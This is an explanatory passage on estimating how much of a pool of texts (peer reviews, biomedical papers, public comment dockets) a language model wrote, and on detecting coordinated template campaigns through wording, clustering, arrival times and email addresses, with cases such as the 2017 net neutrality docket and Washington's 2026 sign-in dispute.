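The theorem assumes that every text in the batch comes from the same source, all human or all machine. Their example is a social media account with many posts. The assumption also fits twenty bug bounty reports from one account, but not a docket, which mixes sources. For mixtures, Liang and colleagues proved separately that the error in *a* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as it does in the table above.

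Chakraborty and colleagues show that dependent texts provide less evidence than independent ones, so a thousand variants of one letter provide far less evidence than a thousand independent letters. The proof by Liang and colleagues assumes that P and Q are known exactly. A larger pool reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from reference texts that don't represent the pool.

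### How much of peer review ChatGPT wrote

Liang and colleagues applied the method to reviews from four AI conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The estimated share of sentences that a model had substantially modified rose from 1.6% to 10.6% at ICLR, from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS and from 2.4% to 6.5% at CoRL. It was 16.9% at EMNLP, a language-processing conference for which they had no earlier data. They found no significant rise in reviews for 15 *Nature* family journals.

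Liang and colleagues also compared groups of reviews within each conference. At ICLR, the estimate was 11.3% for reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% for reviewers who never replied to authors and 3.6% for those who replied four or more times. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim to know the reason for them. Busy reviewers may both use chatbots and reply less.

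LLM use has grown since. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the mixture method to each ICLR paper and review separately. In the latest edition it studied, 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers had an estimated AI share above 15%. Length probably explains some of this difference. An ICLR review has about 26 sentences and a paper has hundreds, so a review's estimate is noisier and more likely to exceed 15% by chance. The company behind Pangram estimated that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 edition were fully AI-generated (cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, 2026).

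The most careful recent evidence comes from an experiment at ICML, another large machine learning conference. In 2026 the conference had two policies, one banning language models from reviewing and one allowing them for understanding papers and polishing text. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to the policies. By Pangram's estimate, people had written 52.2% of the reviews under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% of the others said they had used a model.

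Neither measure is reliable alone, because survey respondents may not admit to breaking a rule, even anonymously, and Pangram may label a polished review as machine-written. However, Pangram's error rates should be similar in both groups, so the 15-point gap is good evidence that the ban reduced use but clearly did not end it. The survey results also support a reduction.

### Excess vocabulary

To produce machine-written reference texts, Liang and colleagues had to guess which model reviewers used and what they asked it to do. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) avoided this guess in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* by adapting the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years. They counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts contained each word, drew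 a straight line through each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022, extended it to 2024, and treated any usage above the line as excess.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. Rewriting one abstract with a model can add at most one to the number containing "potential", so if nothing else caused the rise, models must have processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts.

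Other events also change vocabulary, so Kobak and colleagues checked whether 2024 was unusual. The COVID pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all about the pandemic itself, such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454, nearly all style words that fit any subject, such as "notably". A new disease or research field would not make scientists use these words more often.

To raise the lower bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rare words gave a bound of 13.6%, and a list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024's abstracts, or around 200,000 papers a year. The bound was about 5% for authors in the United Kingdom, about 20% for those in China, and 41% for Chinese papers on computation. They warn that native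 English speakers may be better at deleting the telltale words.

The bound is low because many abstracts would have contained the words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for this. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points, but it can only come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, so the share processed by a model is at least 17/67, or 25%. In general, if *q* is the observed frequency, *p* the frequency expected from people alone and *p*<sub>LLM</sub> the frequency in machine-processed text, then

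*a* = (*q* − *p*) / (*p*<sub>LLM</sub> − *p*)

This is the equation from the worked example. Nobody can observe *p*<sub>LLM</sub> in published papers, but it cannot exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives a lower bound on the machine-processed share. Holzwarth and colleagues looked for a word list so broad that almost every machine-processed text should contain at least one word from it, which brings *p*<sub>LLM</sub> close to 1 and the bound close to the true share. In simulated pools of 100,000 documents, the result was within two percentage points of the true share.

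File compression is an alternative to word lists. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) measured how far gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, could shrink each text. Machine text is more repetitive in structure and compresses better, but the difference became clear only after about 20 sentences, which is longer than many public comments. The difference also weakened among social media posts.

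### Estimates for scientific papers

By any of these methods, machine-assisted writing in science has grown quickly. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the mixture method to 1.12 million papers and preprints. By September 2024, the estimated share of sentences modified by a language model was 22.5% in computer science abstracts, 8.9% in abstracts from *Nature*-family journals and 7.7% in mathematics. The same method gave between 2.4% and 3.4% for November 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so a few percentage points of every estimate are probably error.

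Holzwarth and colleagues give the highest figures. They analysed almost 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, and by December 2025 found signs of a language model in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. In samples of equal length, they found these signs in 68% of discussion sections but only 32% of methods sections.

| Study | Texts | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | ICLR reviews, 2024 | Substantially modified sentences | 10.6% |
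| Liang and colleagues, 2025 | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Substantially modified sentences | 22.5% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Processed abstracts, lower bound | 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts with any sign of a model | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, December 2025 | Abstracts with any sign of a model | 68% |
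| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers, December 2025 | Papers with any sign of a model | 89% |

Estimates vary partly because methods count different units. If every author in a pool had a chatbot rewrite one sentence in ten, counting sentences would give 10%, counting documents with any AI-written text would give 100%, and both would be right. An agency needs to know which it has measured before it announces that "most comments used AI."

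### When the reference texts do not fit

The mixture method depends on having machine reference texts that resemble what senders produce. Two research teams applied it to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, and one estimated 35% and the other 18%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the models and prompts each team used to generate its reference texts. In the 2024 study of peer reviews, Liang and colleagues' estimate for ICLR rose from 10.6% to 16.3% when they generated the reference texts with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues used reference texts from two OpenAI models and acknowledge that they may have missed text from Claude or Gemini.

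Newer models also write differently. In the worked example, suppose senders switch to a model that uses the telling word in 1% of its sentences instead of 2%. If 10% of the pool is machine-written, the word then appears in 0.19% of sentences, and an analyst using the old reference texts would estimate that only 4.7% of the pool was machine-written. An institution would have to rebuild its machine reference texts regularly, and an organised sender could choose a model or a prompt that avoids the usual words.

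Human writing also varies between people and over time. Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that there is no single distribution of human prose, since a schoolchild in an exam and a mathematician proving a lemma write so differently. A regulator would naturally use comments from its own older dockets as the human reference, but a proposal on fishing quotas may attract different people than one on bank fees. People may also pick up words from chatbots, or start avoiding words that sound like a chatbot. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that such changes are small and slow, but their estimate is sensitive to them. In 2022, 83% of full papers contained at least one word from a fixed list of 251 marker words, and in 2025, 95% did. The formula would give a machine-assisted share of 71% if people's own usage had stayed at 83%, but 50% if it had risen to 90%.

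Mass comment campaigns create a further problem that rarely arises in academic pools. Suppose that nobody used a language model to write any of the 100,000 sentences in a pool, but 500 members of a union sent the same letter, which contains the telling word once. The word then occurs in about 600 sentences instead of 100, and the formula gives a machine-written share of 26%. Staff should therefore group copies of the same letter and count each letter once before making an estimate.

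### Polishing and writing

None of these methods cleanly separates text that a chatbot improved from text that it wrote. Light corrections have little effect on the results. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT fix the spelling and grammar of old ICLR reviews, the estimated share of machine-written text rose only from 1.5% to 2.2%. They then reduced old reviews to bullet points and had a model expand these into full reviews. When such reviews made up 10% of a mixture, the method estimated 10.6%, so it counted them as machine-written even though people had supplied the points.

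At the other extreme, a generated text that the sender revises heavily may go undetected. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) uses a similar measure and acknowledges that the measure may miss such texts.

A high share of machine-written text does not necessarily mean that submissions are poor. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports on 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that machine-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower quality. However, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found more references to non-existent papers in fields with more machine-assisted writing, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. It also estimated an excess of 8,140 such references in one biomedical archive in August 2025. An institution worried about worthless submissions would learn more from counting references that match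 no real paper than from measuring how often words like "delves" appear.

### What an institution can decide with an estimate

An estimate that 30% of a docket is machine-written is equally consistent with thousands of citizens each asking a chatbot for help and with one lobbying firm generating thousands of comments under other people's names, because the word frequencies could be identical. The method also does not identify the author of any submission, so it gives staff no grounds for rejecting a particular one or for discounting one side of a dispute.

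Comparisons are more trustworthy than single estimates, because unsuitable reference texts distort both sides of a comparison in roughly the same way. An agency can run the method on dockets from before 2022, treat the estimated share as the method's error, and measure the rise since then. It can also compare groups of comments within one docket, by date or by the position they take. If the estimate is 10% on most days but 80% for one weekend, staff can start looking for an organiser among that weekend's comments. They should first check for innocent explanations, such as a group with many non-native English speakers. For papers published in 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated a machine-assisted share of 72% in countries without a native English-speaking majority, and 37% in the rest.

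The ICML experiment shows that an institution can also measure, without accusing anyone, whether a rule on AI use changes what people send. An estimate of the machine-written share also gives staff the base rate they need before they buy a detector for individual texts. In the example docket, where machines wrote 5% of the comments, one in six flags is wrong. If machines had written half of the comments, about one in ninety would be wrong.

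## Finding submissions that share a template

Similarity between submissions is more direct evidence of a single organiser than the machine-written share of the pool, which does not show whether one organiser is behind it. If a thousand comments from supposedly separate people all derive from one original, somebody wrote that original and spread it. Analysts usually look for such groups in five steps. They remove exact copies, find near-copies by the word sequences that texts share, turn each remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group texts whose numbers are close together (clustering), and read the texts in each group.

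### Copies and near-copies

To find exact copies, a computer uses a hash function to turn each text into a short code. Identical texts always give the same code, so the computer can count copies among millions of comments without comparing every pair. One extra comma changes the code, so analysts often standardize the texts first. *When Models Disagree* (2026) put the 1,260 comments of one US docket into lower case, removed the punctuation and hashed only the first 500 characters of each. It found that 475 comments were near-copies of nine form letters. This check would miss a form letter with a personal sentence added at the top.

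Comparing word sequences identifies letters that share a template even after people have edited them. A letter of 100 words contains 98 runs of three consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle breaks the three runs that contain it and leaves 95. The usual measure of overlap divides the number of runs that appear in both versions by the number that appear in either, which here is 95 out of 101, or 94%.

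| Words changed out of 100, evenly spread | Three-word runs still shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 94% |
| 5 | 83 | 73% |
| 10 | 68 | 53% |
| 20 | 38 | 24% |
| 33 | 0 | 0% |

With every third word replaced, two letters can make the same points in the same order and have no three-word run in common.

Comparing every pair of texts is practical only in small pools, because a docket of 10,000 comments has about 50 million pairs and one of 22 million has about 240 trillion. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* compared every pair within each docket, flagged those that were more than 90% alike character by character, and checked all 47 near-duplicate pairs by hand. For larger pools, a method called MinHash gives every word sequence a random number and keeps the lowest number in each text. The chance that two texts have the same lowest number equals their overlap, meaning the share of all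 their distinct word sequences that appear in both. Repeating this about a hundred times with new random numbers gives a good estimate of the overlap. Only texts that share some of these lowest numbers then need to be compared.

*DOCKET* (2026) used MinHash to group 10.79 million comments by similar wording. The comments came from regulations.gov, the US government's site for commenting on proposed rules. Of the 7.94 million resulting groups, 98.7% contained a single comment, while 424 groups of a thousand or more held 20.3% of all comments. Large campaigns that reuse a letter are therefore easy to find, but if a campaign rewrote every letter thoroughly enough, its letters would be among the single comments.

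### Kao's analysis of the net neutrality docket

The 2017 net neutrality docket contained a campaign that had escaped both kinds of matching. In a 2017 article on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, data scientist Jeff Kao described how he found it. He downloaded more than 22 million comments and hashed them to remove exact duplicates, which left 2,955,182 different texts. Many of these differed by only a few characters or a signature.

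Kao then used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which words appear. Words used in similar contexts, such as "web" and "internet", get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a comment gives a single vector for the comment, so two comments that express the same idea in different words end up close together. The average ignores word order, so this method is better at finding comments with the same vocabulary and subject than at telling support from opposition.

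Kao clustered the comments in two passes. The first found the tightest groups, which Kao removed with a search pattern for each, leaving about two million texts. The second looked for looser groups in a sample of 100,000, using a program that groups texts in crowded regions and leaves out isolated ones. Kao then assigned the remaining texts to these groups or marked them as outliers. The two passes produced nearly 150 clusters and left fewer than 800,000 comments outside them, which was 3–4% of the docket.

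The comments in the largest cluster in favour of repeal had the same tone and meaning, but almost no two were identical. Kao lined them up and found that a program had filled a fixed letter with interchangeable phrases, much as a mail merge fills in names. In an example from Fortune, "people like me" replaced "individual citizens" and "products" replaced "services". Kao counted 1.3 million of these comments, which looked like separate opinions when read one at a time among 22 million others. Hashing had missed them because each was different, and searches for shared strings had missed them because the wording often varied widely between comments.

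Each new slot multiplies the number of possible versions. Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) worked through one sentence from a letter supporting repeal. Its six slots offered 3, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 4 choices, which makes 1,440 versions. A longer template with 13 slots had 419,904. That would still have been too few for the campaign Kao studied, because 1.3 million comments would have used each version about three times on average, and Kao found no comment more than twice. Twenty slots of three choices would have been enough. They give about 3.5 billion versions, and 1.3 million random draws from these should produce only about 240 matching pairs.

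Kao called the comments fake but acknowledged that other explanations were possible and that more work on timing and email addresses would help. Text alone can show that the comments came from one template, but not whether the people named on them had agreed to submit them. Kao disclosed a past summer job with an FCC commissioner who defended net neutrality, and noted that suspicious campaigns existed on all sides.

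### Honest form letters

Submissions often share a template for innocent reasons. Some groups' websites let visitors build a comment from a choice of phrases, and the Technology Policy Institute notes that such a comment isn't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed their true name. The institute counted 325,498 copies of a fill-in-the-blank letter that opposed repeal. About 90% of the comments in its sample of 220,000 matched one of 25 telltale phrases, so most people on both sides had used, or had been given, somebody else's words.

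Variation within a cluster gives some indication of whether people sent the letters themselves. When they do, some delete a paragraph, add a story about their own internet provider or make a spelling mistake. A mail merge varies the text only at its fixed slots. Kao found that comments for net neutrality differed from their form letters more often, while those for repeal came in larger blocks of exact copies. But a website that doesn't let visitors edit the letter also produces exact copies, so a lack of variation is a reason to investigate a cluster, not proof that anyone faked it.

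Removing clusters also does not show what the public thinks. Kao sampled 1,000 comments from outside the clusters and found only three that clearly favoured repeal, which implies that over 99% of these commenters supported net neutrality. The institute analysed the same docket but instead removed comments with throwaway email addresses, and found 68% in favour of repeal. The results differed largely because of what each chose to discard. People who write their own comments are also not a random sample of the public, and agencies do not decide rules by counting comments.

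Agencies can make better use of clusters by reading and answering a repeated letter once, whoever sent it. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that US agencies must consider and respond to all significant comments, and that software that groups similar texts helps them do so. Brookings expects more varied comments to strain these tools and slow rulemaking, which could appeal to advocates who want a delay.

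### Formulaic papers

In journals, the template is usually a study design. NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, collects health data on about 10,000 people every two years, which anyone can download. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used these data to link one factor to one health condition. They found 341, with an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

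Anyone can repeat the method. An author picks a factor such as vitamin D and a condition such as depression, checks whether the two occur together more often than chance would explain, and writes up the association. The latest survey has over 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. Even if none of the variables were related, about 12,000 pairs would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. Researchers who test many pairs are supposed to apply a stricter standard, but authors who each report one pair can avoid this. When Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression and applied a standard correction for 28 tests, only 13 of the associations remained significant.

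Unexplained choices of data also exposed the pattern. Of 14 papers on one blood-based measure of inflammation, only four used all the available survey years. Two of the others studied the measure's link to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had covered diabetes since 1999.

The recipe suits paper mills, businesses that produce and sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Suchak and colleagues suspect that mills are involved, but their count cannot prove it. From 2021 onwards, 292 of 316 papers had a primary author affiliation in China, compared with 2 of the 25 earlier papers. The increase may reflect paper mills, publication requirements for Chinese doctors, or small groups that found an efficient method. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses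 of Big Data Repositories* that separate teams can also test the same hypothesis on the same data without knowing about each other. They warn editors against judging papers by where they come from.

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) later looked for outright repetition among NHANES papers in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*. They searched the papers' titles for 217 factors and 162 outcomes, then read the titles and abstracts of those that matched on both. They counted 411 papers that shared a factor-outcome pair with at least one other and differed only in details such as the survey years or age range. Of these, 12 were published in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Three pairs appeared six times each.

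Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) conducted the most systematic follow-up, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, which tested whether the growth exceeded what earlier trends would predict. They counted papers that mentioned each of 36 health datasets, fitted a forecasting model to the counts for 2014–2022 and extended it to 2025. Counts for nine datasets exceeded the forecast's 95% confidence interval. Together, these nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Titles also became more alike. Among papers on CDC WONDER, a US government database of mortality and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. In genomics papers, which they searched for comparison, no title word gained more than 2.5 percentage points.

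That comparison makes it unlikely that general growth in publishing explains the surge, but it does not identify who wrote the papers. A dataset can become popular for good reasons, and the title words that rose most, such as "database" and "cohort", are ordinary. *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, a separate study of CDC WONDER by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, adds that paper mills vary in what they sell and to whom, so a template learned from one dataset may not expose a mill that uses another.

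### What publishers did

Most publishers responded by restricting the study design, so they didn't have to prove who was behind each paper. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reports that studies searching FAERS, an open US database of suspected drug side effects, for warning signs rose from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024. The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* published 174 of them in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers that year, even though it was rejecting over 80% of such submissions. In July 2025 it stopped accepting such studies unless its editors had invited them.

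Since May 2025, the publisher Frontiers has required health-dataset studies to confirm their results with independent data. Its pharmacology journal has rejected 739 FAERS submissions since July 2024. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that Frontiers and PLOS, a non-profit publisher, would no longer consider studies that relied solely on NHANES, but PLOS itself describes a common set of standards on the research question and the age of the data.

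The *Journal of Global Health* asks authors to declare their earlier papers on such data, what is original in the new one, similar work by others, how they corrected for multiple tests, and their use of chatbots. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* objects that a chatbot can write these declarations too. The demand for independent data is harder to evade because the author needs a second dataset that shows the same result. Maupin and colleagues warn, however, that restrictions may have diverted weak papers to other journals without reducing their number.

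Most of the FAERS papers already published have not been retracted. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who has studied them, told Retraction Watch that journals struggle to retract the papers because they are useless but probably not fake. One of the researchers named in the article replied in its comments that seven graduate students had produced the team's seven papers. A shared template isn't enough to tell whether that account is true or the papers came from a paper mill.

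### When a language model rewords the template

Once anyone noticed the fixed slots in the campaign Kao found, a single search pattern could retrieve all 1.3 million comments. A language model has no fixed slots, so it can write a thousand comments that make the same case and vary the sentence structure, length and tone each time.

Maupin and colleagues tested whether plagiarism checks catch AI-reworded papers. They had chatbots reword published NHANES papers, then changed the numbers to match a slightly different group of participants. Each paper took about two hours. iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that many publishers use, matched 26%, 19% and 14% of the text in the three new papers to existing sources, with no more than 5% from any one source. Under a major publisher's guidance, these scores would not have prompted concern. But matching papers by factor and outcome would still have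 caught all three, because the rewording did not change either.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on whole simulated campaigns, so they knew which channels belonged to each one. They collected over a million messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app. About a fifth of the messages concerned the wars in Gaza and Iran. They then added 5, 10 or 20 simulated channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. For each channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four posts that spread an invented story. They scored each detector by its AUROC, here the chance that it ranked a campaign channel above an ordinary one.

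Searching for identical text found every campaign that copied its posts, but did no better than guessing (0.36 to 0.53) once each channel had its own paraphrase. Comparing shared words and two-word phrases worked better on paraphrases, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 when the story contained distinctive invented names and 0.74 to 0.80 when it was a vague rumour. Comparing the meaning of posts with sentence vectors scored 1.00 for every campaign that posted its story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

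Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel posted a vague story once a day, the meaning detector still scored 0.94, or 0.87 if each channel also wrote in its own style. Even so, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. In the harder case, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign also flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. These false alarms included about 30% of channels on alternative geopolitics but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, apparently because channels that relay the same sources resemble one another.

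Shared templates are probably even harder to find in dockets than on Telegram. A detector can compare dozens of posts from one Telegram channel, but most commenters send only one comment. Everyone in a docket is also writing about the same proposal, so honest comments are more alike than posts about a whole region's news.

An organiser who gives a model three talking points will get comments that make those three points, probably in the same order, even if the wording differs. If commenters each picked three of ten familiar arguments at random, there would be 720 possible ordered sequences, and a thousand comments with the same one would stand out. Real commenters favour a few popular arguments, so their sequences would match more often than that. A campaign's texts may also vary less than those of separate people. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*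 (2026), by the same two researchers, looks for repeated rhetorical patterns, narrow vocabulary and similar meaning across a whole set of posts, without judging whether a machine wrote any one of them. The researchers' Telegram test covered meaning but not the order of arguments, so it is unclear how well order works as evidence.

### Independent people who sound alike

Low variety is weak evidence of coordination if people who use the same chatbot produce similar text anyway. Antonakaki and Ioannidis discovered this by accident when they built a simulated version of Telegram. A single language model imitated 100 real channels, using each channel's description and examples of its past posts. They inserted campaigns again, expecting a harder version of the first test, and the meaning detector's score fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. No one had coordinated the simulated channels, but they were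 about 40 times more alike than the real ones because one model wrote all their posts in response to the same news. This is an extreme case, since real people use several models and many write without one. The campaign channels in the simulation also posted more cover messages, which accounts for some of the fall.

Grant proposals provide evidence from real people who have good reason not to coordinate, because they compete for the same money. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, Qian, Wen and colleagues obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals, including unfunded ones, from two large US universities. The universities had sent them to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Qian and colleagues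 added the public summaries of 131,000 grants that the two agencies had awarded. All the proposals and grants were for projects starting between 2021 and 2025.

They estimated the AI-modified share of each summary with the mixture method. They then converted the summaries into vectors and measured each one's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked these distances from 0 to 100 within each year, so a low rank meant a project was much like recent winners. They also compared each investigator's summaries with one another, controlling for field, year and amount of money. This rules out the explanation that less original scientists simply use chatbots more.

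More AI use was associated with less distinctive projects among both proposals and awards at NSF and NIH. Among awards, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five places out of 100 at NSF and four at NIH. At NIH, the same increase was also associated with a funding chance about four percentage points higher and about 5% more papers afterwards, though not more highly cited ones. NSF showed neither pattern.

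Qian and colleagues tested whether chatbots had merely made the prose less distinctive. They had a model reduce 6,000 summaries from 2021 to bullet points and then rewrite them from those points. The rewritten versions were about as distinctive as the originals, so the projects themselves seem to have moved closer to what the agencies already funded.

The results are correlations, and one explanation may be that scientists use chatbots mainly for their safer proposals. When the researchers used Google's Gemini instead of an OpenAI model to produce their reference texts, the link with distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. They also measured each proposal's distance from past grants, not from other proposals, so the study supports convergence only indirectly. Still, the rewriting test suggests that submissions probably stay about as varied as before when people bring their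 own arguments and ask a chatbot to improve the prose, but are more likely to cluster together when people ask it what to say.

### The null model a clustering claim needs

Anyone who claims that a cluster shows coordination needs a null model, an estimate of what the pool would look like without coordination. Spick and colleagues used two simple ones, a forecast based on earlier growth and a comparison with genomics. For a docket, old comments alone are not enough because people wrote them without chatbots. The null model also has to account for people who independently use the same few chatbots.

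An analyst could use simulation to estimate how large a cluster would form without an organiser. Suppose a docket has 10,000 comments and the mixture method estimates that 30% are machine-written. The analyst takes 7,000 comments from older dockets on similar rules and has several popular models write 3,000 more, on both sides of the issue, each from a different short request that a citizen might type. The analyst clusters this simulated pool with the same settings as the real one, and repeats the whole process 200 times. If the largest cluster of reworded comments never exceeds 260, a real cluster of 240 could have formed without an organiser, but one of 1,100 would need some further explanation.

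The result depends on how closely the invented requests match real ones. Requests that are too uniform produce artificial comments that are too alike, which makes a real campaign look normal, while requests that are too varied make honest chatbot users look like a campaign. The analyst should try several sets of requests, and also plant a campaign of known size in the pool to see whether the method finds it. As more people let chatbots choose their arguments, innocent clusters will grow and small campaigns will become harder to find this way.

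A cluster that far exceeds the null model may still have an innocent source, such as a newspaper column or viral post that a thousand people read before asking a chatbot for help. In the simulated Telegram, ordinary channels that saw a campaign's posts began restating its story in their own words, and the detector flagged some of them as members of the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that telling a campaign from the people it has persuaded will take evidence beyond the texts' content, such as each account's history and who influenced whom.

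## Testing arrival times, names and counts

Someone who uses a language model to reword a letter a thousand times still has to submit every version. Each submission has an arrival time, a name and a network address, and usually an email address. Rewording the letter doesn't change these details, so they can reveal a campaign even when the texts look unrelated.

Outsiders can check only some of these clues. Agencies often publish names and times, and the FCC published email addresses too. Network addresses, which show whose internet connection a submission came through, stay in the institution's server records. In Weiss's experiment, these addresses pointed to a single sender. But an organiser can pay for a service that spreads submissions over many addresses, and hundreds of honest students may share one address. Journals and bug bounty platforms generally also require an account, and its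 history is another clue.

### Bursts and throwaway addresses at the FCC

*Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017), a Pew Research Center study, analysed 21.7 million comments submitted to the 2017 net neutrality docket. Only 6% were unique, and the other 94% each had at least one copy or near-copy.

Comments arrived at an average rate of 172,246 a day, or about two a second. On the busiest day, when activists organised a protest, 1.4 million arrived, or about 16 a second. Yet on nine occasions more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second, and the largest burst had 475,482. People submitting comments independently could not produce such bursts, so software must have uploaded them in bulk.

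A bulk upload does not show that anyone faked the comments, since a petition website can collect them for weeks and then send them all at once. The three largest bursts mostly carried a text in favour of net neutrality from the website battleforthenet.com, while the other six carried texts against it. If the FCC had discarded all nine, it would have lost nearly 700,000 comments on one side and about 500,000 on the other. Hitlin and colleagues warn that bulk filing is not inherently sinister, and that a third party may have borrowed a website's text.

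Burst size can also be a clue. Two of the nine bursts, six days apart, had exactly 86,237 comments each. Unless one figure is a copying error, somebody probably sent the same list of names twice.

Slower surges often have a public cause. More than 2.1 million comments arrived in the five days after the comedian John Oliver asked television viewers on 7 May to support net neutrality. From 30 May to 8 July the average fell to 5,832 a day. An analyst should therefore check a surge against the dates of broadcasts, protests and campaign emails before treating it as suspicious.

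In 57% of comments, the email address was either disposable or shared with at least one other comment. More than eight million comments used disposable addresses, which Hitlin and colleagues identified by matching the part after the "@" to a list of known providers. This method misses services that use random domains, so the true number is probably higher. Another 7,513 comments gave the address example@example.com. However, the FCC told commenters that it would publish their details, which gave real people a reason to use a disposable address.

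### The Washington sign-ins

Washington State's legislature lets people register for or against a bill before a committee hearing by filling in a web form. The legislature's *House Committee Sign In* page states that committee members and staff can see each position, which becomes part of the legislative record. The form asks for a name, address and contact details, but nobody appears to check them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026). Most sign-ins contain no argument, so an analyst has no wording to compare and must rely on names and times.

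In February 2026 the legislature was considering Senate Bill 6346, a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026) reports over 61,000 sign-ins against the bill and about 19,000 in favour for the Senate hearing. By the day before the House hearing on 24 February, that hearing's sign-in list had over 100,000 entries against the bill and fewer than 10,000 others.

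That day, Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, alleged that somebody had padded the list. Its *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* counted 15,573 duplicates among the Senate entries and 22,251 among the House entries, 37,824 in total. The Northwest Progressive Institute, an ally, published a similar figure of about 37,000 fraudulent entries, according to the Seattle talk-radio station KVI (2026).

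Supporters had confirmed far fewer false entries, just over 100. Those who denied signing in against the bill included Victoria Hunt, a state senator who co-sponsored it and whose name appeared twice; Derek Kilmer, a former member of Congress; Larry Delaney, who leads a teachers' union; and Adam Glickman, an officer of a care workers' union. Glickman's entry was timed at 4:32 on a Thursday morning. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* reports that April Berg, who chairs the House Finance Committee, said nearly 200 people had contacted legislators about false entries.

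Republican legislators replied that the opposition was real. The Washington Senate Republican Caucus's *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill* (2026) attributed the numbers to a grassroots call to action. Caucus leader John Braun had said after the Senate hearing that duplicates were a relatively small percentage and appeared on both sides. Let's Go Washington, a group opposed to the tax, told KVI that it had verified 101,062 of the 115,028 House entries against the bill and 53,430 of the 61,359 Senate entries. KVI does not explain how the group verified them.

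Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, described the campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. None of the published analyses of the list offers evidence for that. A short ordinary program, or a few people with a list of names, could have filled in the form, because it required no writing.

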